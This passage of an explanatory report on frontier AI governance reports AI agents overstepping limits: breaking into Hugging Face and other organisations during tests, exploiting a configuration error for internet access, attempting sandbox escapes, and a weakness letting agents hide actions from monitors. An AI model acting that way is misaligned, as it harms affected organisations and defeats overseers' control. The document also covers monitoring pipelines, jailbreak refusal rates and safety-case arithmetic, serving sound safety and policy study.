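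METR considered none of the figures robust, but it still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it would not allow AI research to be fully automated. METR based these conclusions on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which was more informative about Sol than METR's own direct measurement.

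### How well forecasters have done

People who forecast AI progress have mostly underestimated it. In 2022, 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) took part in a forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved.

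| Result | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 0.003% by the superforecasters' estimates. They weren't independent, because one unexpected advance in training could raise every score. The forecasters may therefore have made one large mistake rather than four.

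More recent forecasts have often been too low as well. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a comment on the post, the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and the four best earlier models had already solved three between them.

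Experts surveyed in the spring of 2026 expected METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five, to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

Forecasts for a single year can be much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed predictions from 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about a test of machine learning research, and somewhat too optimistic about a programming benchmark (they predicted 88%, and the result was 80.9%). The group generally expected rapid progress, which probably helped.

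The forecasters were less accurate about some dangerous abilities. They predicted a top score of 62% on a cybersecurity benchmark, but the best model reached 82%. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and similar risks from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI thinks many forecasters were right to doubt that models would invent truly new threats, but underestimated how much models could help non-experts.

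These forecasters had a harder job than a developer predicting its own next model, because they had to guess what any company would build by a certain date, including how much it would spend and which methods it would invent. Their misses show how little even well-informed people can say about methods that don't exist yet. They aren't evidence that scaling laws fail for a fixed design. Across all the resolved questions in the 2022 tournament, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend.

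### How far is "unpredictable" justified?

Developers can predict the loss of a larger model trained by a well-tested method. They can also predict, to some extent, the overall ability of the best models a few months ahead. Epoch AI's trend line through earlier records came within a point of GPT-6 Astra's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), although it could not have predicted how Astra would perform on ARC-AGI-3.

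How well developers can predict a particular ability depends largely on how precise the forecast has to be. Suppose a developer needs to know whether its next model will complete a certain ten-step cyberattack more than half the time. If the steps are independent, the model needs a success rate of about 93% on each one. A forecast of 85 to 90% per step would be enough to answer the question, because it implies success in 20 to 35% of attempts. A forecast of 91 to 96% is just as precise, but it implies success in 39 to 66% of attempts, so the developer still wouldn't know whether the model will succeed more than half the time.

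"Unpredictable" best describes abilities that nobody has thought to test, and what a model will do with a new training method or harness, because developers often have no earlier results to extrapolate from. Some of these abilities are found by accident. For example, METR set out to measure Sol's software skills and found that it was good at uncovering the answers.

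## How does the idea of a frontier change safety work?

Engineers usually know what a machine can do before they decide how to make it safe. The developers of a frontier model often don't, because they find out what the model can do by building it, and they may still be finding out after customers have started using it.

Anderljung and colleagues based their 2023 proposals on the idea that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and that testers can overlook them. If so, a regulator can't simply list the dangerous models and write rules for them. Developers also struggle to prevent every misuse of a widely used model, and once a model or its abilities have spread, other people can get around the original safeguards.

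The proposals have three parts. Experts, companies and governments would set safety standards together and revise them quickly as the technology changed. Regulators would learn what happens inside the companies through disclosure rules, monitoring and protection for whistleblowers. Finally, the rules would need enforcement. An authority could penalise violations, or a company might need a licence to release a frontier model, and perhaps even to develop one.

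American state laws have so far supplied mainly the visibility. Each company still decides for itself which abilities count as dangerous.

Anderljung and colleagues also drafted a first set of standards. A developer would test whether a model has dangerous abilities and how well people can control it, let outside experts examine it, and use the results to decide whether and how to release it. The developer would repeat the assessment if anyone discovered something important about the model after release. For frontier models, they suggested stricter practices, such as assessing the risk before training and avoiding large jumps in capability between generations. Smaller steps should make surprises less likely, but Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3 showed that they can still happen.

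### Tying safeguards to test results

The leading companies turned ideas like these into safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds in advance. If tests show that a model has a specified dangerous ability, the company must have specified safeguards in place before it goes further. Because this requirement depends on test results, nobody has to predict when the ability will appear.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early frameworks. Each set conditions for halting development and release if the company's safeguards fell short. They also called for tests designed to draw out a model's full capabilities, typically during training, before release and after release.

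OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework covers risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and AI that improves itself, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The first version called for new tests at least every time a model's effective training compute doubled, counting better algorithms as extra compute. A tenfold increase in effective compute over the previous model is about 3.3 doublings, so it would require at least three rounds of tests.

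Tests near a threshold seldom give a clear answer. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, L the expected harm from treating a dangerous model as safe, and c the cost of the extra safeguards. The safeguards are worth having when

p × L > c.

If a mistake would cost 50 times as much as the safeguards, a 2% chance that the model is dangerous is enough to justify them, so a company that waits until it is sure will usually add them too late.

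OpenAI adopted a cautious rule of this kind when it said it would plan as though each new model could reach "High", its second-highest cybersecurity level. A model at that level can develop working attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy break-ins.

### From "cannot rule out" to a restricted release

After several days of tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the highest level, "Critical". The company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

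A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks, all without human help. It is also Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target.

OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. The threshold therefore changed how the company developed the model, weeks before anyone could buy it.

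OpenAI then looked for better evidence. Astra got a perfect score on an existing benchmark, but the answers might have been in its training data, so the company built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tried the model on well-protected real software, where it found flaws nobody knew about. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared Astra the company's first Critical model.

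Words such as "many" and "well-protected" leave room for judgement, and OpenAI was judging its own model. It also decided whether its safeguards were good enough. A Critical rating doesn't forbid a release, but the company must first conclude that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

Part of that risk comes from people who misuse the model. When OpenAI tested requests designed to get around the restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or 59%. For Sol, it would be over 99%.

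Real attempts are not independent, and a request that gets past the model's refusal still has to get past separate detectors. But the calculation shows why refusals alone are not enough. OpenAI set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky, and at first planned to give the most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers.

This caution could also disrupt ordinary customers' work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and stop it, even if the work had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

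OpenAI also had to consider that Astra might do harm without anyone asking it to. OpenAI built tests in which a model given a very hard task could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

The more tests a model passes without misbehaving, the stronger the evidence that it rarely misbehaves. If a model misbehaves with probability p, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after 300 clean tests the true rate could still be 1%. At that rate, a model used a million times would misbehave about 10,000 times. The model could also behave well in this kind of test and overstep its limits in another.

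Astra's release began in early September. On 5 November OpenAI released another Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, but only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla began releasing fixes. If OpenAI had withheld the model from everyone, including its own researchers, those flaws would have remained until someone else found them.

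### What Anthropic no longer promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began as the same kind of framework, with a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety roadmaps and Risk Reports, several of which METR has reviewed.

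A reasonable argument for the change is that if one company stops while equally advanced rivals continue, the dangerous abilities still arrive at about the same time, and the company that stopped has less influence over how people use them.

But the lead changes hands every few weeks, so significant leads are rare and the policy would seldom require Anthropic to stop. Companies are most tempted to hurry when competition is close, which is also when pausing would put them at a disadvantage.

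### When the danger comes before the release

Testing only the finished model is too late if the model can do harm during development. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI believes the safeguards in its public products would have prevented this, which suggests the agents had more freedom during testing than they would have had in public use. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

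OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for very long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, adjusted the model and its monitoring, and restored limited access. It found that better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

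Real use revealed faults that testers had not imagined, which supports releasing a model in stages, beginning inside the company. Staged release works only if the faults are small enough for the company to survive and correct them.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues more broadly in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that external testing needs to start before a model is finished. Testing only the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. A misaligned model could also do serious damage while only employees are using it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk depends on the company's procedures as well as on the model, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do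 the earlier testing itself, but the incidents support the argument.

Written rules did not yet fully cover the internal use of models. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, covered internal use only where a model might get around human oversight.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer, while researchers used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check the safeguards. The largest run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI also required Astra to pass an alignment test before more employees could use it.

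OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which look at the whole sequence of actions. The company estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power needed for whatever it monitors. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of spotting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

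The new rules did not prevent another incident. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access during training, and OpenAI halted the training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, after an 11-day pause (ANI, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). By then a wider review of past activity was under way, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents.

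During the pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. OpenAI had released the original Astra to customers despite its dangerous abilities because it trusted the model's behaviour and safeguards. The problem with GPT-6.1 was its behaviour, which a capability threshold does not measure. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

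OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sorts the company's safeguards by stage. Researchers contain a model in restricted environments during development, test its alignment and monitor it closely once employees use it, and guard against large-scale misuse after release. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, describes a new "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control room speeds up only this last step, because someone must first notice the problem and decide to give the order.

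### Arguing that a training run is safe enough

Under a capability threshold, a company may continue if its tests find nothing dangerous, even though the tests may have missed something. A safety case instead requires the developer to show that the system is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used such arguments.

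*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing AI systems, including training them, as well as to deploying them. OpenAI moved in this direction in August, when it demanded more evidence of alignment before starting its largest RL run. By November it was introducing safety cases that would require such evidence throughout training, according to IT之家, and it accepted that they would slow its releases.

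A simplified case for an RL run might assume that the model will attempt a million tasks. Smaller runs suggest that it will try something forbidden once in every 10,000 attempts, which makes 100 times. Its restricted environment stops 99% of these actions, and the monitors catch 90% of the rest in time. The expected number of serious escapes is then

1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1,

or one for every ten such runs. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad an escape would be.

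Writing the argument down lets a reviewer challenge each number. The figure for the monitors is doubtful, because a model that can break out of its environment may also be good at hiding. If the monitors caught only half of these actions, the expected number of escapes would rise to 0.5. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors.

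The estimate from smaller runs is harder to fix because a larger model may not misbehave at the same rate. A safety case for training therefore depends on predicting the behavior of a model that doesn't exist yet. Developers can update the case during the run, once they have a partly trained model to test, but it will still leave out any danger that nobody has thought of.

### Who checks the developer?

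A safety case is a weak check if only its author reads it. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an outside audit could provide. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. The audits would cover the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions. Findings would expire when the assumptions behind them stopped being true, which might happen within days or weeks at a frontier company.

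In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began to give some outside evaluators inside access. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise.

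The public learns little from this access if evaluators can't report what they find. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared exposing trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, only to remove confidential information. But details of how a company trained a model can be both valuable secrets and important evidence of the risk.

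Evaluators also need funding and employees at AI companies who will talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) found no settled answer on who should fund them. It also reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this.

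Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly, so that embedded evaluation doesn't become a formality. METR and Redwood's review shows that outsiders can find weaknesses a company has missed. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

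Lessons from one company's incident may also never reach other companies. In its study of 24 countries, the World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Do safety researchers need frontier models?

Anthropic's 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* makes the best-known case for safety research at the frontier. It argues that some dangers may appear only in very capable models, and some safety methods may work only on them, so researchers who study weaker models could miss both. OpenAI's chief scientist has described related reasoning by that company's leaders, who came to believe around 2017 that they could reach the frontier, and influence the effects of AGI, only by scaling up.

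The incidents of 2026 support the scientific part of this argument. Nobody could have learned how agents break into a company's systems, or how to stop them, by studying a model too weak to break in.

The objection is that a company that builds frontier models to study them also competes with other developers, which gives them a reason to hurry. Anthropic acknowledged this trade-off in its essay. OpenAI helped drive the rapid rise in machine intelligence for years, and its chief scientist now worries that nobody is prepared for that rise to continue.

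Safety researchers who need access to frontier models don't necessarily have to build them. METR's team at Anthropic can study the company's models without training its own. Researchers can also do a lot with open-weight models, which are only months behind the best closed ones. But embedded evaluators need the developer's permission. If the more cautious companies stopped building frontier models, evaluators would have to ask the less cautious ones for access.

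Building frontier models for the sake of safety therefore helps only if the caution it adds to the rest of the industry outweighs the extra speed. There are signs of both. Altman quickly matched Amodei's promise to admit evaluators, which suggests that good practice can spread between rivals. But competition also shaped the conditions under which Anthropic would now pause.

### Calls to slow down

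In the summer of 2026, around 1,300 employees of the leading Western AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and chief scientists from several companies, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, reproduces and supports the statement in *Import AI 467*. The signatories feared that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not demand an immediate slowdown.

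A simple game shows why they wanted tools first. Two companies get 3 points each if both slow down and 1 point each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever its rival does, a company gets one more point by racing, so both race and get 1 point each instead of 3. Promises don't change this if neither company can check on the other. If both can check, each can agree to slow down for as long as the other does.

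People who oppose a slowdown may accept this logic but reject the point values. If rapid progress brings large benefits and the dangers are manageable, two racing companies could be better off than two slow ones, and there would be no dilemma. CNBC reported that President Trump has praised the companies' "self-policing" and is reluctant to hold back an industry that is driving the economy, though he did encourage them to work with outside evaluators. A delay would also keep useful tools from defenders, as the Firefox flaws show. And if one company or country ignored the agreement, the careful ones would get 0 points.

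Supporters can answer that self-policing did not keep OpenAI's agents inside their test environments. The company's two pauses show that a developer can stop briefly without an agreement. But because they lasted only days or weeks, they are weak evidence about whether any developer could sustain a year-long pause.

By the end of November OpenAI itself was asking for common limits. *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна, reported the company's proposal that developers should prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. They would first have to show that they can monitor a system's behaviour well enough. The proposal would also limit how far AI may surpass people, though this limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. If everyone followed the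 same rules, cautious companies would not lose business to reckless ones.

Such a limit needs a measure of intelligence, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the model's loss. If the loss falls from 2.00 to 1.95, perplexity falls from about 7.4 to 7.0. Because loss is predictable, developers could often tell before a training run whether a model would cross the limit. But loss is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. For example, a better harness can let a model do more without changing its perplexity.

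## What does attention to the frontier do to other research?

Frontier developers compete with everyone else in computing for chips, money and skilled people. They also produce models and methods that other researchers use, so their effect on the rest of the field depends on how much they share as well as how many resources they take.

### Chips, money and people

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated in May that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half together. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates for each developer, published in September, with two possible world totals from the May analysis. Compute is measured in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

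| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6.13 million | 38% | 51% |

The world total is uncertain because nobody knows exactly how long buyers take to install new chips. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The figure for Google DeepMind could be from 1 million to 2.5 million, because Google also uses its chips for cloud customers and its other products.

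Universities probably get little of the remaining compute. Epoch AI thinks much of it goes to smaller language-model companies, people running open-weight models, and recommendation systems on sites such as Instagram. Some of it runs models for biology and robotics, which have improved as researchers adopted the transformer and other ideas from language models.

The leaders' share is also growing. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's computing power and kept quadrupling theirs each year while the world's tripled, they would have 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration and doubts that such growth can continue without an economic transformation. But the price of renting chips already rose by about 30% in early 2026, probably because of demand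 from these two companies, so a researcher with a fixed budget could buy about 23% fewer hours.

Public research money has become more concentrated too. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that spending at the best-funded American computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year of a survey, but barely changed at the poorer ones. In the 2025 financial year, the US National Science Foundation made about 20% fewer new grants with roughly the same total funding. Allen and Taufer worry that universities will hire in the few areas that funders favour, which include quantum computing as well as AI, and that researchers will choose projects they can get funded over those they think matter most. They present this as something to investigate.

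Industry competes for technicians as well as famous researchers. In late 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta hand-delivered soup to some of the scientists he wanted to hire and offered them enormous pay. Participants in the discussions behind *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) complained that industry "poached" the technicians who kept college computers running. In some departments, a lecturer did the job unpaid.

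### What university researchers can use

In a 2024 survey cited by Allen and Taufer, the typical academic AI researcher could use about four chips at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Four chips are enough for some useful work. Hugging Face's standard small experiment for SmolLM3 took eight chips a day and a half, so four similar chips could finish it in three days. But Khatri and colleagues used 400,000 chip-hours to study reinforcement learning, which would take four chips more than eleven years.

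Research conditions vary widely between countries. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports that Australian institutions averaged 355 chips per 1,000 active users in 2024. *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026) quotes a student who had worked through the mathematics of neural networks by hand but lacked "the intuition that comes from seeing models learn and fail in practice". That intuition is the start of research taste and is hard to acquire without running experiments.

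Shared public computers help other research. An American pilot programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. But researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on national systems between 2014 and 2023.

Companies also give academics free or discounted access to frontier models. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examines ten programmes that offer models or compute. Nine said who could apply, but six didn't say how long access would last, and seven reported nothing about how people used it. Lavinda had won a 25-person workspace from one provider. The university required approval even for free AI tools, and 18 days after requesting it, Lavinda had received only an automatic ticket number. The provider could already count the workspace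 as a success, though this is only one case.

It is less clear that researchers with little compute do less important work. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that papers using more compute tended to get more citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) studied papers from leading language processing conferences and reached the conclusion in its title. Both can be right, since a well-known group may attract more chips and more citations without one causing the other. Citations are also a poor test of importance because they partly measure how fashionable a topic is, which favors work on frontier models.

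### Which questions need a frontier model?

Researchers have to study the newest models to find out what they can do or whether their safeguards work. Someone with four chips can do this if the developer agrees.

For questions about how training works, a small open model is often better. A researcher can see all its training data, change one thing and train it again. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) describes an example called grokking. Researchers trained transformers with about 100,000 parameters on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The models first memorised the training examples, then much later, and quite suddenly, began to solve new ones. Each problem has one right answer and the network is tiny, so researchers can trace how it calculates. But grokking and the abrupt changes seen in other small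 models don't settle why large models sometimes seem to improve suddenly.

Some findings from small models carry over to larger ones. OpenAI's scaling law for GPT-4's loss, fitted to much smaller models, held at full size. But Marin's models trained stably without QK-Norm at 8 billion parameters and not at 32 billion. One likely reason for the difference is that loss changes gradually with scale, while a training run can look stable until something inside it grows past a limit.

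A finding can also fail to carry over between models of the same size. Ravindran and colleagues mention that some models improve during reinforcement learning even when their rewards are random. This suggests that training can draw out abilities a model already has, but the effect seems to occur only in certain model families. A researcher who tested just one of these families could easily conclude, wrongly, that the effect is general.

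Universities could therefore test ideas on several small models from different families, and developers could check the best results at full scale. Ravindran and colleagues recommend a similar method for a single team, tuning a model's settings on small versions and then running a short check at the intended size.

### Harms from ordinary and specialised systems

Many people who suffer harm from AI never encounter a frontier model. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, quoted by Making Science Public, pointed to systems for policing, job interviews and airport surveillance that were inaccurate and biased against people of colour, women and disabled people. He thought looking for risks that might never exist distracted from these problems. Swali (2023), in *Gender is the missing frontier at the UK's AI Safety Summit*, also objected to putting abstract risks ahead of everyday harms.

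The Ada Lovelace Institute adds that risk depends on where people use a system as well as what it can do. A model far behind the frontier can cause unexpected harm in a new setting, especially if nobody has tested it there or consulted the people affected. A developer's tests of the model alone would miss such harm.

Toner and Fist accept much of this criticism. They write that discrimination, disinformation and job losses do not come mainly from the most advanced systems, and that frontier rules would address only a small part of what AI policy has to deal with. They defend those rules as one part of a larger policy. This is a good defence of the rules, but it justifies the policy as a whole only if governments write the other parts too.

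The Consumer Federation of America (2025) argues that a chatbot for children and an algorithm that sets prices need different rules because they cause different harms. Neither rule would need a compute threshold. Nor would a rule against biased hiring programs, since a program that took a millionth of the compute used for GPT-4 can be just as biased.

Specialised models are a harder case for frontier rules, because a model for biology could be dangerous even if it can't hold a conversation. Toner and Fist think governments will probably have to manage these risks too, though perhaps with different regulations. The 2023 executive order partly addressed the problem by setting a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A model trained on such data with 10²⁴ operations would have been at ten times that threshold, but it is at only a hundredth of the general threshold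 in California, New York and Illinois.

### Is the label hype?

Helfrich (2024) argued in *The harms of terminology* for rejecting the term "frontier AI". Ravindran and colleagues summarise the broadest version of this criticism, which is that frontier AI is hypothetical and draws attention away from real harms. That version has been harder to defend since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

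Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that frontier companies need enormous investment and have mixed announcements of small improvements with warnings about how dangerous their models are. Such warnings can also work as advertisements. Woodward and Rogoyski object to reports that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue", because people had reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test.

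The best reply is independent testing. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested whether models could carry out a simulated attack on a company's network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. With their safeguards off, the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven out of ten attempts. A company's warning can be true even if the company profits from it. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves conclude that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence.

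Other critics object to the metaphor. Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) connects it with land grabs and gold rushes, and warns that people have long used the idea of a frontier to excuse exploitation. Supporters of the term could switch to "most advanced AI" without losing much. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* describes "frontier AI" as very helpful for discussing the most advanced models of the moment, but says that governance shouldn't focus only on them.

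Frontier rules might also favour large firms. Toner and Fist warned in 2023 that powerful companies could shape the rules to suit themselves, but noted that a high compute threshold exempts small developers. Restrictions on open-weight models are a bigger risk for small firms. After reports in July 2026 that the US government was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta published a joint defence of open models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. Limits would have hindered some of the two companies' cheaper competitors, though that doesn't make their security concerns false. The defenders of open models had interests too, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run one.

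### Choosing the smallest model that works

Ravindran and colleagues, at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, reject the assumption that the largest model is the natural place to start. Their "frugal AI" fixes what a task requires, asks whether it needs AI at all, and then picks the cheapest system that meets the requirement with a safety margin. In symbols, it chooses the model m that minimises

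cost(m), subject to performance(m) ≥ requirement + margin.

A frontier developer is closer to doing the reverse, maximising performance with whatever money it can raise.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a public service needs 92% accuracy and aims for 94% to leave a margin. A small model scores 90% and costs 0.05 rupees per question, a medium one scores 95% and costs 0.40, and a frontier model scores 97% and costs 4. The medium model is the cheapest one that meets the target. At 100 million questions a year, it saves 360 million rupees compared with the frontier model.

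Sometimes a language model only needs to do a small part of the job. In one of the framework's examples, a simple decision tree diagnoses a crop disease from soil data, and a small language model on a local machine explains the result in Tamil. This would suit rural areas with unreliable internet and avoid some of the cost of advanced chips, since an H100 costs up to $40,000.

Efficiency alone doesn't guarantee lower consumption. If each question takes a tenth of the resources but people ask twenty times as many, total use doubles. Ravindran and colleagues therefore want each public programme to declare a limit on its total use of resources. They also suggest recording every case where an agency used a frontier model when a smaller one would have been enough.

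The approach still depends on the frontier to some extent, because a distilled model needs a large one to learn from, as Ravindran and colleagues acknowledge. Frugal AI also works best when people know what they need, and nobody could have written a precise requirement for an ability that no model had yet shown.

### Should other countries build their own?

Schwab and colleagues use "AI middle powers" to mean countries that host no frontier developer but can still influence how companies use models within their borders. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models, but with too little compute to count as frontier developers.

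These countries learned in June 2026 how easily they could lose access. The US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Access partly returned within weeks, but Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to use such powers again. They compare this to satellite navigation, where the possibility of the United States denying access to GPS helped persuade Europe to build Galileo.

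Yet they think building frontier models is unrealistic for nearly every other country. The cost of a leading training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and forecasts for late 2027 put it at $1 billion to $3 billion per model. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, compared with about 5 megawatts for the British supercomputer Isambard-AI. A country that buys a cluster usually has to buy American chips, and it still lacks the leaders' experience.

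Europe is the strongest counterexample. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each, which would bring it close to frontier-scale hardware. But SpaceXAI's largest site already has around 550,000 chips, and the frontier will have advanced by the time the European sites are running.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend cheaper kinds of independence. A country can run open-weight models on its own computers, for government and essential services, at a cost of tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a model to a national language costs less than $10 million, and testing models and training specialists costs tens of millions a year. A country could spend $100 million on computers, $50 million on ten adapted models, and $30 million a year for five years on people. That totals $300 million, a tenth of the price of the cheapest frontier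 cluster.

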